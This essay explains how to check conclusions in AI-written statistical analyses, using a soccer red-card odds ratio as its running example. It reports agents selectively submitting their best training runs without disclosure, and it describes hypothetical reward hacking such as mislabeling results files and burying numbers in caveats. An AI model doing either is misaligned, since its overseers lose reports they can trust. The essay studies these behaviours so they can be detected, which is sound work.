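Suppose an AI analyst reports an odds ratio of 1.31 for red cards, the median in the original soccer study, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.56. The ratio compares the darkest-skinned players with the lightest-skinned, who in this example get a red card in 0.43% of games. With R for the odds ratio and p₀ for the lightest-skinned players' rate, the darkest-skinned players' rate is

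p₁ = R × p₀/(1 − p₀ + R × p₀) = 0.0056

or 0.56%. The difference is about 0.13 percentage points, which is one extra red card in roughly 750 games.

| Sentence in the report | Does it follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The odds of a red card were 31% higher." | Yes | This is what an odds ratio of 1.31 means |
| "Red cards were about 31% more likely." | Yes, in this case | For rare events, odds and probabilities are almost the same |
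| "Players were 31 percentage points more likely to get a red card." | No | The difference is about 0.13 points |
| "Dark-skinned players get more red cards in soccer." | Not without evidence from elsewhere | The data cover men in the top divisions of four countries |
| "Referees discriminate against dark-skinned players." | Only with further assumptions | The difference could have other causes |

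A program can check the first three sentences. The second would be wrong if red cards were common. If the lightest-skinned players got one in 40% of games, the same odds ratio would put the darkest-skinned players at 47%, making them only 17% more likely to get one. The mistake in the third sentence exaggerates the difference by a factor of more than 200, yet a hurried reader could easily miss it.

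The conclusion that referees discriminate would follow if dark-skinned and light-skinned players committed equally serious fouls equally often, in comparable matches, and no unmeasured variable explained the difference in how referees treated them. An honest report can state this as a condition: "If players' behaviour was the same, referees treated them differently." Someone checking the report can confirm that it includes the condition, even if nobody can establish whether the condition is true.

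Analysts can also claim too much from a result that is not significant. Suppose a smaller dataset gives the same odds ratio of 1.31 with an interval of 0.90 to 1.91. The result is not significant because the interval includes 1, but the interval also includes odds that are 91% higher. An analyst can therefore say that the data do not show whether there is a difference, but cannot conclude that there is no bias.

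To claim that any difference is negligible, the analyst could decide in advance which odds ratios are too close to 1 to matter, such as 0.95 to 1.05, and check that the whole interval falls inside that range. Even then, equal rates of red cards would not rule out bias, since dark-skinned players might commit fewer fouls but get just as many cards.

Language models often drop the limits on a claim when they summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

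The newer models tested tended to do worse than the older ones. All ten are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current models, but the result is a good reason not to rely on telling a model to be accurate. A simple test is to compare the population, place and period in a conclusion with those in the data.

Other researchers have studied using AI models to check claims. *RIGOURATE* (2026) scores how far a claim's wording exceeds its evidence, and includes a middle category for partly supported claims. "Darker-skinned players got more red cards because referees are biased" would belong there, because the estimate supports only the first half. *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025) asks a model to find evidence for a claim outside the abstract and introduction, then judge whether it justifies the conclusion. Excluding those sections is sensible because they often just repeat the claim.

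Models have been poor at finding errors in whole papers. *FLAWS* (2025) tested them on machine-learning papers with inserted errors, and no model located more than 39.1% of the errors, even with ten guesses per paper. Some of the insertions may not have been real errors, so a perfect score may have been impossible. Checking a conclusion should also be easier than searching a whole paper, because the checker already has the sentence, the estimate and the interval.

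Checking an interpretation requires the output of the analysis as well as the text of the paper. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an AI reviewer that reads only the paper could not tell if all the supporting experiments had been made up.

A possibly simpler check is to have a second model reanalyse the data and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. In Holtdirk and colleagues' study, the model matched the original conclusion in 80% of cases but the original effect size in only 24%. On 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the model matched 95% of the conclusions and 40% of the effect sizes, while people matched 83% and 28%.

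This doesn't show that the model was better at interpreting results. It had instructions to test the original claim using the paper, while people were freer to choose their own approach. And the only possible verdicts were support, opposite and inconclusive, so two analysts could agree on "support" even if one of them reported an effect 200 times too large.

A conclusion can also follow from a bad analysis. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers that each linked a single factor to a health condition using the same American health survey. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Many health conditions have several related causes, and the papers did not account for this or for the number of associations that researchers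 could have tested. "People with more of this factor were more likely to have the condition" might still describe the estimate correctly in every paper, and a checker that saw only the estimate and the conclusion would pass them all.

### What the report leaves out

Readers of a published article usually can't tell what else the researchers tried. Gao and Xiao found hints in their ten papers. In one, only the published way of constructing the sample, out of several, gave p < 0.05. In another, a test from an earlier public version was missing from the published article, and the test showed no effect when the agents reran it. Neither case proves that the authors hid anything, because analyses also change during peer review and journals limit space.

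An AI analyst leaves a much better record. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case study, *InnovationEval*, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, but their transcripts show that they did it knowingly. A program can count the specifications in a transcript and compare the total with the number disclosed in the report, so a developer could reward accurate disclosure directly. This requires a complete transcript, and even a complete one won't include options the analyst never thought of.

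Checking how analysts' choices affect the results takes more work because someone has to run the alternative analyses. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, did this for 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the claims were reproducible, and 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction under other analyses. A model that added "the results are robust" to every report would therefore often be wrong, even about well-documented research. More experienced teams found less robustness.

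### The question and the measures

Research can pass every check described so far and still measure the wrong thing. *Trust in data* (Bishop, 2026) gives the example of a 2020 study by Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya on whether research funded by the US National Institutes of Health uses newer ideas than other research. They treated the words and phrases in an article's title and abstract as its ideas, and dated each idea by when the word or phrase first appeared in the medical literature. Their data and code are public.

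Bishop looked up an article about sexual partnerships among African-American crack smokers. The data listed "customer", "spouse" and "close friend" among the article's ideas, but "crack" and "cocaine" did not appear anywhere in the database. The article's eight words and phrases counted as 22 contributions. "Spouse" counted six times because it belonged to three categories of idea and the journal belonged to two subject categories.

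Rerunning the code would reproduce all of this exactly. The multiple counting would bias the comparison only if it affected the two groups of articles differently, which Bishop's example can't show. The missing words are a more basic problem, because a list that lacks an article's main subject is a poor measure of how new the article's ideas are.

Knowledge of the subject helped Bishop find such problems. Handedness, one of Bishop's research topics, was not on the list, and the database had filed articles about it under several different phrases and categories. A model with broad knowledge could do similar spot checks, and it would be worth testing how many known problems it finds. But calculating an error rate requires an agreed right answer, and experts may disagree about what counts as a new idea. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their system can't establish whether a paper's measures capture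 what its authors meant to study.

### What happens when a model trains against the checks

The error rates above come from models that had not trained against these checks. If a check becomes part of the reward, training can teach the model to exploit the check's weaknesses. For example, Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program relies on the labels in the result files, and the agent writes those labels. An agent could learn to label a standard deviation "mean error" so that the program certifies the wrong number. A developer could prevent this by having separate, fixed code save and label the results.

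Checking only a few numbers can also miss problems in the rest. The official judge in that benchmark considered only two or three questions about where each paper's numbers came from, and it rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers highly. The program checked far more numbers and certified just 14% of those in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the judge rated similarly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 gets the headline numbers right and is less careful with the rest, but they would need more human labels to confirm this. If so, training against the judge would do little to improve the other numbers, and choosing numbers at random for each check would work better.

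A checker may also miss errors because it tends to make the same ones as the writer. Suppose 10% of a writer's reports contain a serious error. If the checker misses a fifth of these errors, 2% of all reports pass with a serious error. If it misses four-fifths because it shares the writer's errors, 8% do. Training would then remove the errors the checker catches and leave the rest, so the pass rate would rise much faster than the quality of the reports.

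Using a different company's model as the checker should help, but models from different companies are still trained on much of the same literature. *FLAWS* also found that errors written by GPT-5 were generally harder to detect than those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a checker that works well on one model's errors may work less well on another's.

The easiest way to pass a check for unsupported claims is to claim very little. The conclusion "Skin tone may play some role in refereeing", for example, contains no number to verify and no clear exaggeration. A developer could require every conclusion to state the estimate, its unit, the interval, the groups compared and whether the claim is causal. The developer could then give another model only the conclusion and test whether it can recover the direction and rough size of the effect. It would be able to do so from "one extra red card in roughly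 750 games" but not from "some role".

A model might learn to get around that requirement too, perhaps by giving the right number and burying it in caveats. Developers could keep some checks out of the reward and have people apply them to a random sample of reports. If the model's reward keeps rising while its results on those held-out checks stay flat or get worse, it is probably learning to satisfy the checks used in the reward instead of writing better conclusions.
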